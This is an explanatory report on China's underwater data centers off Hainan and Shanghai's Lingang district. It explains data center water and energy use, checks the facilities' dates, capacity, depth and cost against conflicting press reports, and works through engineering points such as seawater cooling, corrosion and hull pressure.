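# China's underwater data center off Shanghai and the debate over its environmental merits

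## Why do data centers use so much water?

China runs a data center in the sea off Shanghai, partly to save the fresh water that data centers on land use for cooling. People disagree about whether this is good for the environment, and the experts in Eco-Business's *Concerns raised as data centres go underwater in China* want more information about its effects before underwater data centers become more common.

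A data center is normally a building full of servers, the computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and operate AI models. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Unlike a motor, which converts much of its electricity into motion, a chip only switches tiny currents on and off, and electrical resistance turns the energy of those currents into heat. A site with 10 megawatts of servers therefore has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, day and night, or the equipment fails.

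AI has made this heat more concentrated. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) report (Spencer and Singh, 2026). By 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

### From the chip to the atmosphere

Heat leaves an ordinary data center through a chain of loops. Fans blow air across metal fins on the chip or, in denser racks, liquid runs through a plate pressed against it. The warmed air or liquid passes its heat to cold water in a set of coils. That water flows to a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator. Its compressor moves the heat into a second water loop at a higher temperature. The second loop runs to a cooling tower, where the warm water trickles down through a stream of outside air. A small part of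 the water evaporates, carrying heat into the atmosphere and cooling the rest, which returns to the chiller to collect more.

The loops inside the building are closed and lose very little water. The tower is open, and most of the loss happens there.

Some sites use only part of this chain. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Digitalisation* (2025) describes a shorter circuit, in which water flows from the tower through the coils and back. Another common method, direct evaporative cooling, needs no tower. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres are gobbling up water they cannot replace* explains that this method passes hot air from the data center through water-soaked pads, where the evaporating water cools the air. This water also leaves as vapor.

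Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. Real cooling towers need more, because the chiller's compressor adds its own heat and because evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the mineral-rich water and replace it with fresh water. The Oxford e-Research Centre estimates that a small 1-megawatt data center with traditional cooling uses 26 million liters a year, or about 3 liters per kilowatt-hour if it runs at full load. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the average American data center needs more than a million liters a day, as much as three average hospitals combined.

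Operators accept this because evaporation saves electricity. It can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, so the chiller runs less or not at all. The alternative on land is dry cooling, in which fans blow air over sealed pipes, as in a car radiator. *Tech Thirst*, an analysis by Le and Selvaraju of the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that for every kilowatt-hour the servers use, dry cooling saves about 2.15 liters of water but needs an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The extra electricity use is large in hot climates and smaller in cold ones, where dry cooling works better.

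### Which water counts?

Much of the confusion about data centers and water comes from two distinctions that news reports often drop.

Water use can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawn water is everything a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumed water is the part that does not return to the same source in usable form, mostly because it has evaporated. A power station that pumps river water past its condensers and returns it a few degrees warmer withdraws a lot of water but consumes little. A cooling tower withdraws far less but consumes most of it. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), points out that large withdrawals can strain aquifers and rivers in dry regions even when some of the water returns.

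Analysts also distinguish between direct water use, which occurs on site, and indirect use, which occurs at the power plants that supply the site. Coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and then need more water to condense the steam. In the United States, where fossil fuels supply 56% of data centers' electricity, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) cites a federal estimate of about 211 billion gallons (800 billion liters) of indirect consumption. Le and Selvaraju say only that indirect use in the United States can be more than twice direct use. The ratio depends heavily on how water use is assigned to each kilowatt-hour. Hydropower is the hardest case because reservoirs lose water to evaporation whether or not data centers use the electricity.

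Direct water use is the smaller part, but it still matters because a data center draws its cooling water from one local supply, often fastest in hot weather, when other demand for water is also high. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million liters in 2021, a year of severe drought, against earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. That amount would be negligible in a national total, but Aczel and colleagues report sustained opposition from local farmers. Le and Selvaraju project that by 2030, regions under high or extremely high water stress will account for 34% of the direct water that data centers consume worldwide.

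### Two ratios: PUE and WUE

The industry has a standard ratio for electricity and another for water.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. A site that draws 13 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of servers has a PUE of 1.3. The ideal is 1.0.

Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the number of liters used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. A site that uses 5 million liters in a year while its servers use 10 million kilowatt-hours has a WUE of 0.5.

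PUE does not reflect where the electricity comes from or how much useful computing the servers do with it. WUE usually counts only the water used on site, so an operator can improve it by switching to dry cooling, even if power plants elsewhere burn more coal to supply the extra electricity.

Operators' WUE figures also vary widely. Le and Selvaraju collected the latest ones: 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour for Amazon Web Services, 0.19 for Meta, 0.27 for Microsoft, 0.59 for Digital Realty and 0.91 for Equinix. They warn against reading these as a ranking, since the companies treat leased buildings differently, and Amazon and Meta calculate the ratio from water withdrawn rather than water consumed. Amazon's own regional values run from 0.02 in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta. At Microsoft's average, a megawatt of servers running all year would use about 2.4 million liters, less than a tenth of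 the Oxford figure for traditional cooling. So how much fresh water moving into the sea could save depends heavily on the land-based site used for comparison.

### How much electricity goes on cooling

Cooling also uses electricity, and estimates of its share of a data center's total vary. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* puts it at roughly 40% for an ordinary data center, and the Oxford e-Research Centre puts it at up to 43% in the United States. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives about 7% for efficient hyperscale sites, the very large ones that big cloud companies run, and over 30% for less efficient sites that ordinary firms run for themselves.

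If cooling takes 40% of the electricity, the servers get at most 60%, so the PUE is at least about 1.67. If cooling takes 7%, the PUE can be as low as 1.08.

Efficient new sites owe their efficiency mainly to leaving the chiller off for much of the year. Servers tolerate warmer air than the industry once supposed, and operators put up barriers to keep the racks' hot exhaust away from their cool intake air. In mild weather, these sites can cool with outside air alone. Liquid cooling helps further because even quite warm liquid can cool a hot chip, and warm liquid can release its heat outdoors without refrigeration. Le and Selvaraju expect this to limit water use as well. AI servers produce much more heat, but liquid cooling at the rack makes dry cooling practical in more places, so water use need not rise in proportion.

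A new cooling method can save at most the electricity that cooling already uses. A data center with free cooling could therefore use up to 40% less electricity than one where cooling takes 40% of the total, but at most about 7% less than a good hyperscale site.

### Why the sea is a good place to put heat

Seawater can take over the work of the tower, and often that of the chiller, because of two physical properties.

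Warming a liter of seawater by one degree Celsius takes more than 3,000 times as much energy as warming a liter of air. To remove 1 megawatt of heat with a temperature rise of 5 degrees, a cooling system needs about 50 liters of seawater a second, which one modest pump can supply, or around 170 cubic meters of air a second. Data centers on land make up for air's low heat capacity by evaporating water. An underwater data center consumes no fresh water for cooling because the seawater absorbs the heat by warming slightly.

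Seawater's temperature is also steadier than the air's. Air can warm by 10 or 15 degrees between dawn and mid-afternoon, and engineers have to size a cooling plant on land for the hottest and most humid afternoon it will face. The sea takes weeks to change by a few degrees. Shallow coastal water still gets a good deal warmer between winter and summer, but chips commonly run at 60 degrees or more, so even summer seawater is cool enough to take their heat, at least if the equipment between chip and sea is good.

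### National and world totals

Spencer and Singh estimate that data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's demand. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) In 2025, the IEA projected that consumption by China's data centers would grow by about 175 terawatt-hours, or 170%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies a rise from roughly 100 terawatt-hours to 280.

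Total water use is much less certain. Le and Selvaraju estimate that data centers consumed 222 billion liters directly for cooling in 2025. They expect as much as 644 billion in 2030, or 388 billion if operators adopt water-saving methods aggressively. The engineering firm Arup cites a higher IEA estimate of 560 billion liters a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030.

The Rystad and IEA totals imply that data centers worldwide use an average of a little under half a liter of cooling water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, China's data centers would have used roughly 50 billion liters on site for their 100 terawatt-hours. The true number could easily be half or double that, since water use per kilowatt-hour varies a hundredfold across Amazon's regions alone.

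The largest figure in circulation is 9.3 trillion liters by 2030, about fourteen times Le and Selvaraju's worst case. Aczel and colleagues at the United Nations University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health published it on June 3, 2026. News reports recast it as water that data centers themselves use. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, wrote that data centers "consumed" 4.5 trillion liters in 2025 and would need twice as much power and water by 2030.

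The report itself instead counts the water footprint of generating data centers' electricity. Aczel and colleagues multiplied a projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030 by the worldwide average water footprint of a kilowatt-hour, just under 10 liters on their figures, to get 9.32 trillion liters. They discuss on-site cooling elsewhere in the report, as a pressure on local supplies, but do not add it to this total. The 4.5 trillion liters for 2025 comes from the same calculation with 448 terawatt-hours, a lower estimate of consumption than the IEA's. Since the rate per kilowatt-hour is practically the same in both years, the predicted doubling of water use simply follows from the predicted doubling of electricity use and doesn't account for changes in how the world generates electricity.

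Ten liters is also a high rate, and it is an average over very different grids. Aczel and colleagues put Brazil, which has many dams, 191% above the world average and the United States well below it, and they give bioenergy a water footprint more than 30 times that of coal. Their accounting presumably includes evaporation from reservoirs and the water that energy crops take up. That is a defensible way to measure a footprint, but the ten liters are not simply water running through cooling towers.

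The choice of rate can even change which cooling method uses less water overall. At 10 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity for dry cooling would use between 3 and 7 liters at the power plant to save 2.15 liters on site. If that electricity came from wind turbines, which need almost no water to run, dry cooling would save nearly the full 2.15 liters overall.

Seawater cooling replaces the 222 billion liters used on site and the future growth in that use. It can reduce the 9.3 trillion liters only to the extent that it lowers a data center's electricity use or is paired with a power source that uses less water.

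## What did China put in the sea, and when?

China has two underwater data centers, with servers in sealed vessels below the surface. The older one is off Lingshui, a county on the southern island of Hainan. The newer one is about 10 kilometers off Lingang, a free-trade and high-tech district on the edge of Shanghai. HiCloud (Hailanyun in Chinese) developed both. Much of the confusion about them comes from reports that give one site's figures for the other, or that describe what HiCloud plans to build as if it already existed.

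### Hainan, 2022 to 2025

Before either site there was a pilot in 2020. Maintenance costs were a major problem with that design, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Accounts of when the Hainan facility started differ by about three months. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) gives December 2022. JW Insights' *Hainan Undersea Data Center runs smoothly since the first module launched* dates the launch of the first module (HiCloud's term for a sealed vessel with its servers) to March 31, 2023. Perhaps workers lowered the module in December and HiCloud opened it to customers in March. By June 2023, according to JW Insights, the facility had two modules and two clients, and a third module was on the way. Wang and Chen report in *Data hubs advance digital economy* (2025) that HiCloud completed the first phase in November 2023.

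The Hainan modules are steel vessels. Each weighs 1,300 tonnes, sits 35 meters underwater and holds 24 racks with room for up to 500 servers, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Activates World's First Commercial Underwater Data Centre in Hainan*. Undersea cables connect them to a station on shore, which houses the power distribution, networking and monitoring equipment.

On February 18, 2025, HiCloud lowered another module at the site, for AI. It handed the whole module to Paratera, a company that sells computing time, and China Daily reported that about 10 companies had signed up to use it for AI, industrial simulation, game development and marine research. Su Yang, HiCloud's general manager, told Xinhua that the cluster could perform 675 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and that it rivaled medium-sized facilities on land. If Su's figure refers to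 the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, about 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would match it. A cluster of that size is useful but small by the standards of companies that train leading AI models.

### Lingang, June 2025 to May 2026

The Shanghai project formally began on June 10, 2025, when HiCloud signed an agreement with the Lingang district's administrative committee and the district's investment company. HiCloud would invest 1.6 billion yuan in two phases. The first was a 2.3-megawatt demonstration facility, which Su expected to be running by September. The second would bring the total to 24 megawatts. Construction started the same month, according to Scientific American.

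At the end of September, Wang and Chen gave October 15 as the planned launch date. The launch event took place six days later, on October 21, according to the district authority's *World's first wind-powered underwater data center launched in Lin-gang* (Lin-gang Special Area, 2025). The partners also signed an agreement at the event on a much larger 500-megawatt project. The trade publication offshoreWIND.biz, in *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026), describes the October announcement as the completion of construction.

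On February 10, 2026, Zhang reported in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* that the first phase had started running. The state broadcaster CGTN reported the opening a day later in *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center officially put into use* (2026).

Many foreign reports give May 2026 instead. *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (China Daily, 2026) dates the official start of operation to May, and *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026) dates "full commercial operations" to the same month. *How China built world's first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai* (The Indian Express) reconciles the dates by describing February as a trial and May as the commercial launch.

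Earlier reports contradict the May date. Caixin Global places the commercial launch in February. On March 28, Qilu Evening News' *深海『数据心脏』硬核突围* (2026) reported that several companies had moved in and that their AI servers were running at full load. On April 7, Seetao's *Offshore wind power directly connected to underwater data center put into operation* (2026) announced full commercial operation. February is therefore the best date for the start. The May date may reflect a wave of national media coverage that month, including CGTN's *Why is China putting AI data centers under the sea?* (2026), more than any change at the site.

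The word "launch" adds to the confusion because reports used it for the signing in June 2025, the ceremony in October and the start of operation in 2026. Someone who reads only the headlines could easily think there are several data centers instead of one.

### What happened in November 2026?

The November 2026 reports are about the existing Lingang facility, which had been running for nine months. None of them records a new module going into the water that month.

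A patent study helped revive interest in the subject. On November 14, the South China Morning Post covered an analysis by two specialists from Tianjin, and Guancha's *关乎算力基建的关键领域，中国专利占全球样本的80%* (2026) relayed the story in Chinese. The researchers screened patents on underwater data centers from 2006 to June 2026 by hand and kept 168, about 80% of them Chinese. UA.News' *China holds about 80% of underwater data center patents* puts the others at 17 from South Korea, eight from the United States and six from European countries. Before 2014, American, Norwegian and Canadian organizations did most of the work, with fewer than three applications a year, and China has led only since 2021. The study is decent evidence of where companies and institutes are working on the idea, but a patent count doesn't show how many of these designs anyone has built.

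Guancha's article also describes the Lingang facility at length, including its weight, depth and capacity. A reader who missed the line dating the facility's start to the beginning of the year could mistake the article for news of a new deployment.

Environmental concerns resurfaced at about the same time, when Soha, a Vietnamese news site, relayed an article by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news organization, about how the Lingang facility might affect marine life. Eco-Business had covered similar concerns before November.

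Michigan Public's *Underwater data centers could test environmental protections in the Great Lakes* (2026) reported on November 11 that two underwater data centers were operating off China, which is consistent with Hainan and Lingang being the only ones. The article covered DeepGreen Holdings' requests for preliminary permits for underwater data centers in Cook Inlet, Alaska, and the Gulf of Maine.

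The Lingang data center could still expand soon. In June, Caixin Global reported that phase two would break ground later in 2026, but in mid-November Guancha described only the 2.3-megawatt first phase as in use.

### Which figures are right?

Four figures for the Lingang facility cause most of the trouble.

| | Figure often reported | What it describes | Lingang facility as built | Source for what is built |
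|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 24 MW | The full two-phase plan | 2.3 MW | Zhang; CGTN |
| Depth | 35 m | The Hainan modules | About 10 m | CGTN |
| Equipment | 2,000 servers | Uncertain, possibly Hainan | 192 racks | CGTN |
| Cost | 1.6 billion yuan | The full two-phase plan | Part of that sum | Xinhua |

The capacity error matters most because it makes the facility look ten times larger than it is. It may have started with the district authority. Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026) announced the launch of a project with "a total capacity of 24MW" and did not mention phases. offshoreWIND.biz repeated this but also explained the two phases. Qilu Evening News called 24 megawatts the current pilot scale, and Canakci gave it as the facility's capacity. The Indian Express wrote that the project had begun at 2.3 megawatts and then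 "scaled" to 24.

There is no good evidence for such an expansion. Zhang describes a single module with a capacity of 2.3 megawatts. In mid-May, when the expansion would have had to be finished or nearly finished, CGTN reported that the site "currently operates at 2.3 megawatts". Reaching 24 megawatts would take about ten modules of the present size, or four or five of the 5-to-7-megawatt modules that Guancha reports the designers want to build next.

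The same mistake affects other figures. Canakci equates 24 megawatts with the electricity needs of roughly 20,000 households, so on the same basis the existing facility is equivalent to about 2,000. The annual electricity saving that many reports quote, 61 million kilowatt-hours, is also for the full plan.

Reports usually call the 2.3 megawatts "capacity" without specifying whether it means the IT load, which is the power drawn by the servers and network equipment, or the total including cooling. The difference is modest. If 2.3 megawatts is the total, a PUE of 1.15, the upper limit set by the project's designers, would leave 2.0 megawatts for the IT equipment.

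Trend Hunter's *China Launches Its Lingang Underwater AI Data Centre* (2026) is among the sources that give a depth of 35 meters. That matches the depth of the Hainan modules, but no vessel could sit that deep at Lingang, where the water is 10 meters deep according to Guancha. HK01's *全球首創！中國將數據中心搬到海裏 節能省電增效的「中國方案」* cites a slightly different figure from the state broadcaster CCTV, which puts the part holding the servers 10 to 15 meters below the surface. The site is shallow by both accounts, and a steel platform rises 32 meters above it.

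The number of servers is less certain. *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026) gives 2,000, and Trend Hunter gives nearly 2,000. Trend Hunter pairs its figure with Hainan's depth, so the figure may also come from Hainan, where four modules of 500 servers would make 2,000. The figure is still possible for Lingang, because 2.3 megawatts would give each of 2,000 servers 1.15 kilowatts, which is plenty for an ordinary server. But a server with eight high-end AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, and the facility could power only about 230 of those. The number of racks is therefore a safer guide to the facility's size.

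HiCloud's reported cost of 1.6 billion yuan covers both phases. The dollar figures in the press, from about $223 million to $240 million, are all conversions of this sum. Dividing it by the 2.3 megawatts in operation gives a cost per megawatt about ten times too high.

### How big is that?

The Lingang facility is small for a data center. Shanghai AtHub, which builds and runs data centers for Alibaba and other internet firms, had 35 in operation in 2024, with a combined IT load of 371.1 megawatts, according to Wenhui Daily (2024). They averaged 10.6 megawatts each, more than four times the size of the Lingang facility.

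New sites on land in Shanghai are larger still. In 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization approved a list of planned data centers that included several with 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts each, two of them in Lingang. The underwater facility has about one-eighth as much power as one of these sites and about one-sixteenth as many racks. Its racks are denser, at roughly 12 kilowatts each compared with 6, which suits AI servers. If HiCloud builds the full 24 megawatts, the facility will have a third more power than one of these planned sites.

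The Hainan data center's power draw is probably of the same order of magnitude as Lingang's. Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, reports that a standard module draws 0.5 to 1 megawatt. The newspaper is not a strong source for an engineering figure, but if the figure is right, three or four modules would draw 1.5 to 4 megawatts.

Running at full power all year, the Lingang facility would use about 20 million kilowatt-hours, or around 0.02% of the 100 terawatt-hours that China's data centers used in 2024, according to the IEA. Its direct environmental effect, good or bad, is therefore tiny at the national scale, and it matters mainly as a test of whether the design is worth copying.

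### Who owns, built and uses it?

HiCloud leads the project and is the investor named in the 2025 agreement. Its parent, Beijing Highlander (Hailanxin), makes marine navigation and communication equipment and is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*.

State-owned companies are also heavily involved. Seetao lists Shenergy, an energy company owned by the city of Shanghai, along with China Telecom and the Shanghai electronics group INESA. The construction contractor was CCCC Third Harbor Engineering, part of the state-owned China Communications Construction. Its crew carried the server cabin 220 kilometers by sea from Qidong and lowered it onto steel piles at 0.1 meters a minute, with a gap of only 18 centimeters between the legs of the frame and the piles. Some reports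 name HiCloud as the builder because it developed the project, while others name China Communications Construction because it did the marine engineering.

The Hainan facility also involves both the state and private companies. Highlander developed it with backing from the provincial body that manages Hainan's state-owned assets, and its clients include Alibaba Cloud.

Qilu Evening News names three tenants at Lingang: China Telecom, INESA and LinkWise, a local provider of computing services. They use the servers mostly to train and run AI models, and INESA has set up a cluster in which everything from the chips to the operating system is Chinese. CGTN mentions plans for cross-border data services for online retail, shipping and trade.

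Two of these three tenants, China Telecom and INESA, also helped develop the project. Their presence shows that the servers are being used for real work, but it is weaker evidence of demand than contracts with outside customers would be. The roughly 10 companies signed up for Hainan's AI module are somewhat better evidence.

### Is it a world first?

Lingang is not the world's first underwater data center, although a June 2026 Gizmodo headline and the district authority both called it that. Microsoft ran servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 in an experiment called Project Natick, and HiCloud's own Hainan facility is also older than Lingang.

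The Indian Express is also wrong to call Lingang the first commercial use of the technology. Hainan was serving two clients by June 2023, more than two and a half years before Lingang opened. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls Hainan the first commercial facility. Su makes the same claim, contrasting Hainan with Natick, a research project that never became a business.

The narrower claim that Lingang is the first underwater data center connected directly to an offshore wind farm appears to be true. Fortune (2026) says it "may be" the first to run on wind power, and Caixin Global presents the direct connection as a claim, but neither names an earlier example. Few underwater data centers exist, which makes it easier to be first. Qilu Evening News also calls Lingang the first commercial underwater data center in shallow, silty water, a description that mostly distinguishes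 it from the company's other site.

Caixin Global reports that the facility can draw power from the onshore grid and backup diesel generators as well as from the wind cable.

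## How does the underwater data center work?

The Lingang facility is a steel vessel full of servers that stands in shallow water beneath a platform. The Hainan facility uses smaller modules that lie entirely under water, with no platform above them.

### The Lingang structure

The platform is the only part visible from a boat. Caixin Global reports that it carries the power equipment and is 32 meters tall. The Chinese news site Huanqiu says it stands a little over 20 meters above the sea. The figures could both be right if the 32 meters are measured from the seabed, since the water is about 10 meters deep.

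The server vessel rests on steel piles below the platform. It has four levels of about 160 square meters each and holds 192 racks. That makes 48 racks per level and a little over 3 square meters per rack, including aisles, about the same as in an ordinary server room.

Caixin Global describes the vessel as a cylinder, while Yu (2026) calls it a "steel cube" in *Deep Sea, Hot Data*. A cylinder is more likely because round walls resist pressure much better than flat ones. A round floor of 160 square meters would be about 14 meters across. Standard racks are about 2 meters tall, so four levels need at least 9 or 10 meters of height. The vessel must therefore fill nearly the whole depth of the water.

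The often-quoted weight of 1,950 tonnes may include the steelwork around the vessel. Caixin Global gives it as the vessel's weight, while Huanqiu gives it as the total weight. Either way, buoyancy supports much of the weight, because a cylinder 14 meters wide and 10 meters tall displaces about 1,600 tonnes of seawater. The piles therefore have to keep the vessel from shifting in the tide as well as hold it up.

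### What the platform changes

HiCloud meant to expand the Hainan site by adding modules, and Wang and Chen report a plan for 100 of them in three phases. The single vessel at Lingang holds as many racks as eight Hainan modules.

The Lingang vessel also weighs much less per rack, about 10 tonnes compared with 54 for Hainan's 1,300-tonne modules. This is probably partly because Hainan's modules sit in deeper water, which requires a stronger hull, and partly because they have no piles and must be heavy enough to stay on the bottom. w.media's *Beneath the waves* (2025) calls Lingang an upgraded "2.0 version" because of its wind power, but the change in structure is at least as large.

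The platform keeps transformers and switches dry and within reach of a crew arriving by boat. Caixin Global says this arrangement overcame a major hurdle from the 2020 pilot. People may also be able to climb down from the platform into the vessel, since Huanqiu's reporter describes seeing the servers at work on the seabed. At Hainan, by contrast, a repair may require raising a whole module.

The drawback is exposure to weather. Wave motion weakens with depth, so a module at 35 meters escapes most of it, but the Lingang structure passes through the surface and is exposed to its full force. A Shanghai Water Authority report on restoration work at Sheshan Island, off the mouth of the Yangtze to the north, gives an idea of the conditions. It records a tidal range of up to 4.7 meters, surface currents that can exceed 3 meters a second and a wind of 30.5 meters a second during a typhoon in 2005.

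### From the chip to the sea

Each rack at Lingang draws about 12 kilowatts, little enough for air cooling to still work. As in an ordinary data center, fans blow air past the chips, and the warmed air leaves through the back of the rack.

Huanqiu and Guancha both say that an "unpowered" refrigerant loop then takes the heat to the seawater. Neither explains the term, but it fits a well-known device called a thermosiphon, which works as follows:

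1. The hot air passes over a radiator containing a liquid refrigerant that boils at a low temperature.
2. The refrigerant boils and absorbs the heat. A kilogram of a common refrigerant takes up about 180 kilojoules this way, so a 12-kilowatt rack boils off roughly 67 grams a second.
3. The vapor rises through a pipe to a heat exchanger above the racks.
4. Seawater on the other side of the exchanger's metal wall cools the vapor until it turns back into liquid.
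5. The liquid runs back down to the radiator under its own weight.

This loop needs no motor, whereas a chiller uses most of its electricity to run its compressor. But without a compressor, a thermosiphon can only move heat from a warmer place to a cooler one, so it works only while the sea is colder than the server room air.

The Hainan data center seems to cool its servers more directly. MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* describes pumps that send seawater straight through radiators on the backs of the racks, as Microsoft did in Project Natick. Leaving out the refrigerant lets the servers run slightly cooler at the same sea temperature. But a leak could then destroy a rack, because the pipes beside the electronics carry salt water instead of a refrigerant that escapes as a non-conducting gas.

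### Is the cooling passive or pumped?

Accounts of Lingang seem to conflict on whether its cooling system is powered. TechRadar's *China unveils 'world's first' underwater data center* refers to "passive cooling", and the Chinese reports call the system unpowered. But Canakci writes that seawater circulates through copper pipes, which suggests pumps.

The system most likely has two loops, one for refrigerant and one for seawater, and "unpowered" describes only the refrigerant loop. The seawater almost certainly needs pumps, because carrying away 2.3 megawatts of heat with a temperature rise of 5 degrees takes about 115 liters a second. Designers could instead hang pipes outside the vessel and let the tide flow past them, but cooling would then depend on the current, which slackens several times a day, and the pipes would be hard to clean.

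Pumping also uses little electricity. If the pumps have to overcome as much resistance as lifting the water 10 meters, they need about 16 kilowatts, or 0.7% of the facility's power, which is all that engineers would save by doing without them.

Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that cooling as a whole would use about a tenth of an underwater data center's electricity. For a total of 2.3 megawatts, that is 230 kilowatts, about 14 times what the seawater pumps alone need. Fans presumably account for part of the rest. Li was speaking of underwater data centers in general, but his estimate suggests that "passive" cooling still uses electricity.

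Silt is a harder problem than pumping power. Huanqiu reports that the water off Lingang is high in sediment. Around Sheshan Island, each cubic meter of seawater carries an average of 0.22 to 0.43 kilograms of suspended sediment. If the water at Lingang is similar, about 3 tonnes of silt would pass through the heat exchanger every day. Most of it would flow back out, but some could settle where the flow is slow, and even a thin layer of mud slows the transfer of heat.

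### Does it cope in summer?

Yu and Huanqiu both give the average annual sea temperature at the site as 15 degrees Celsius. This average is a poor guide to conditions in the warmest weeks of the year, when cooling is hardest.

In March 2025, a survey at 12 stations around Sheshan Island found surface water temperatures between 8.05 and 10.38°C, with an average of 8.9°C. Air temperature is a rough guide to summer water temperature because shallow coastal water follows it with a delay of a few weeks. The air at Sheshan averages 28.6°C in August and 17.1°C over the year, so the sea off Lingang probably reaches 27 or 28°C in late summer, and an annual average of 15°C looks a little low.

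Water at 28 degrees is cool enough for the chips, but the air entering the servers has a lower temperature limit than the chips do. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so each step between that air and the sea needs a temperature difference. If the seawater warms by 5 degrees in the exchanger, the refrigerant condenses at 2 degrees above the warmed water, and the radiator cools the air to within 3 degrees of the refrigerant, then the air returning to the servers is 10 degrees warmer than the sea.

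The servers would get air at 19 degrees when the sea is at 9 degrees, as in March, and at 38 degrees when the sea is at 28. The industry's usual guidelines recommend air no warmer than 27 degrees, and manufacturers commonly allow up to 35 for ordinary servers.

These numbers are illustrative and assume good heat exchangers, and HiCloud has several ways to close the gap. Pumping twice as much seawater would halve its temperature rise and make the air 2.5 degrees cooler. Some servers tolerate air at 40 degrees. A small compressor could help on the worst days, and Li's estimate of a tenth of the electricity is high enough to include one. Liquid-cooled chips would largely avoid the problem because they can use coolant at 40 degrees or more.

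So the facility can probably run through the summer, but less efficiently than in winter, and perhaps with some machinery that needs power, even though the cooling is described as "unpowered". The design limit of 1.15 for PUE doesn't show how much of the cooling electricity is used in August, but monthly figures from the facility's first summer, in 2026, would.

Greater depth can help with cooling because the summer sun warms the top of the sea most, and water at 35 meters can be several degrees cooler than at the surface. Lingang gets little of this benefit because strong tides mix its shallow water from top to bottom. The Hainan site is deep enough to benefit, but its climate is tropical.

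### Keeping the sea out

Seawater adds about 1 atmosphere of pressure for every 10 meters of depth. At the foot of the Lingang vessel, the extra pressure is therefore about 1 atmosphere, or 10 tonnes per square meter of wall. At 35 meters it is about 3.5 atmospheres, or 36 tonnes per square meter. The inside can stay at normal pressure, so the hull has to bear the difference.

The danger at these depths is buckling, in which a thin wall suddenly folds inward like the side of an empty can. The steel itself is easily strong enough not to be crushed. By a standard engineering formula, a cylinder 14 meters wide and 10 meters tall with walls 20 millimeters thick (HiCloud's actual thickness may differ) would buckle at about 0.6 atmospheres of outside pressure, less than the pressure at its base. Floors that brace the wall every 2.5 meters would raise the limit to about 2.5 atmospheres. That would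 be enough for Lingang but not for the deeper modules at Hainan, which helps explain why those modules weigh so much for the racks they hold.

MERICS lists sealing and corrosion among the main engineering problems. Steel rusts in seawater because salt lets electric currents flow between parts of the metal while dissolved oxygen drives the reaction. The water around Sheshan Island contained about 10 milligrams of oxygen per liter in March 2025, enough to sustain this reaction. Marine engineers normally protect steel with thick epoxy paint and with blocks of zinc or aluminum bolted to it. The blocks corrode more readily than steel, so they dissolve in its place, and divers can replace them.

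Steel usually corrodes most in the splash zone, where waves keep wetting it and air keeps supplying oxygen. Hainan's modules lie far below this zone, but the legs of Lingang's platform pass through it. Lingang's design makes the electrical equipment easier to maintain, but the steel in the splash zone needs more care.

Barnacles and oysters, both among the dominant animals on Sheshan's shore in the March 2025 survey, settle on almost any hard surface in the sea. On the hull they mostly add weight and drag, but inside a seawater pipe they narrow the flow and insulate the metal. Copper is useful for these pipes because it conducts heat about eight times as well as ordinary steel and slowly releases ions that discourage larvae from settling. Many antifouling paints also rely on toxic copper ions, so they can pollute the water.

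Moisture inside the vessel can do as much damage as a leak. Water condenses from air at 25°C and 50% relative humidity on any surface colder than about 14°C. In March the sea would keep an uninsulated hull at around 9°C, so water would run down the inside of the walls. Operators can prevent this by drying the air, insulating the hull or both.

Another option is to replace the air with nitrogen, as Microsoft did in Project Natick. Dry nitrogen contains neither the moisture nor the oxygen that corrode electrical contacts, and it can't sustain a fire. But people can't breathe it, so if they visit the server levels at Lingang, as Huanqiu's account suggests, the vessel must contain ordinary air at least during those visits. Lingang would then lack one feature that Microsoft thought might explain its servers' low failure rate.

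### Power and data

Lin-gang Special Area's *UDC leader in Lin-gang launches new era of computing power upgrading* describes the basic connection as a composite submarine cable. Such a cable carries electricity through metal conductors and data through glass fibers inside the same armored sheath. The two can share a cable because the magnetic field around the conductors doesn't disturb the light in the fibers. MERICS says the Chinese cable makers Zhongtian Technology, Tongguang Cable and Hengtong Group benefit from the Hainan project.

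The Lingang data center sits between the wind farm's two phases, according to Lin-gang Special Area. Huanqiu reports that the turbines are 500 meters away. The link to land is about 10 kilometers long.

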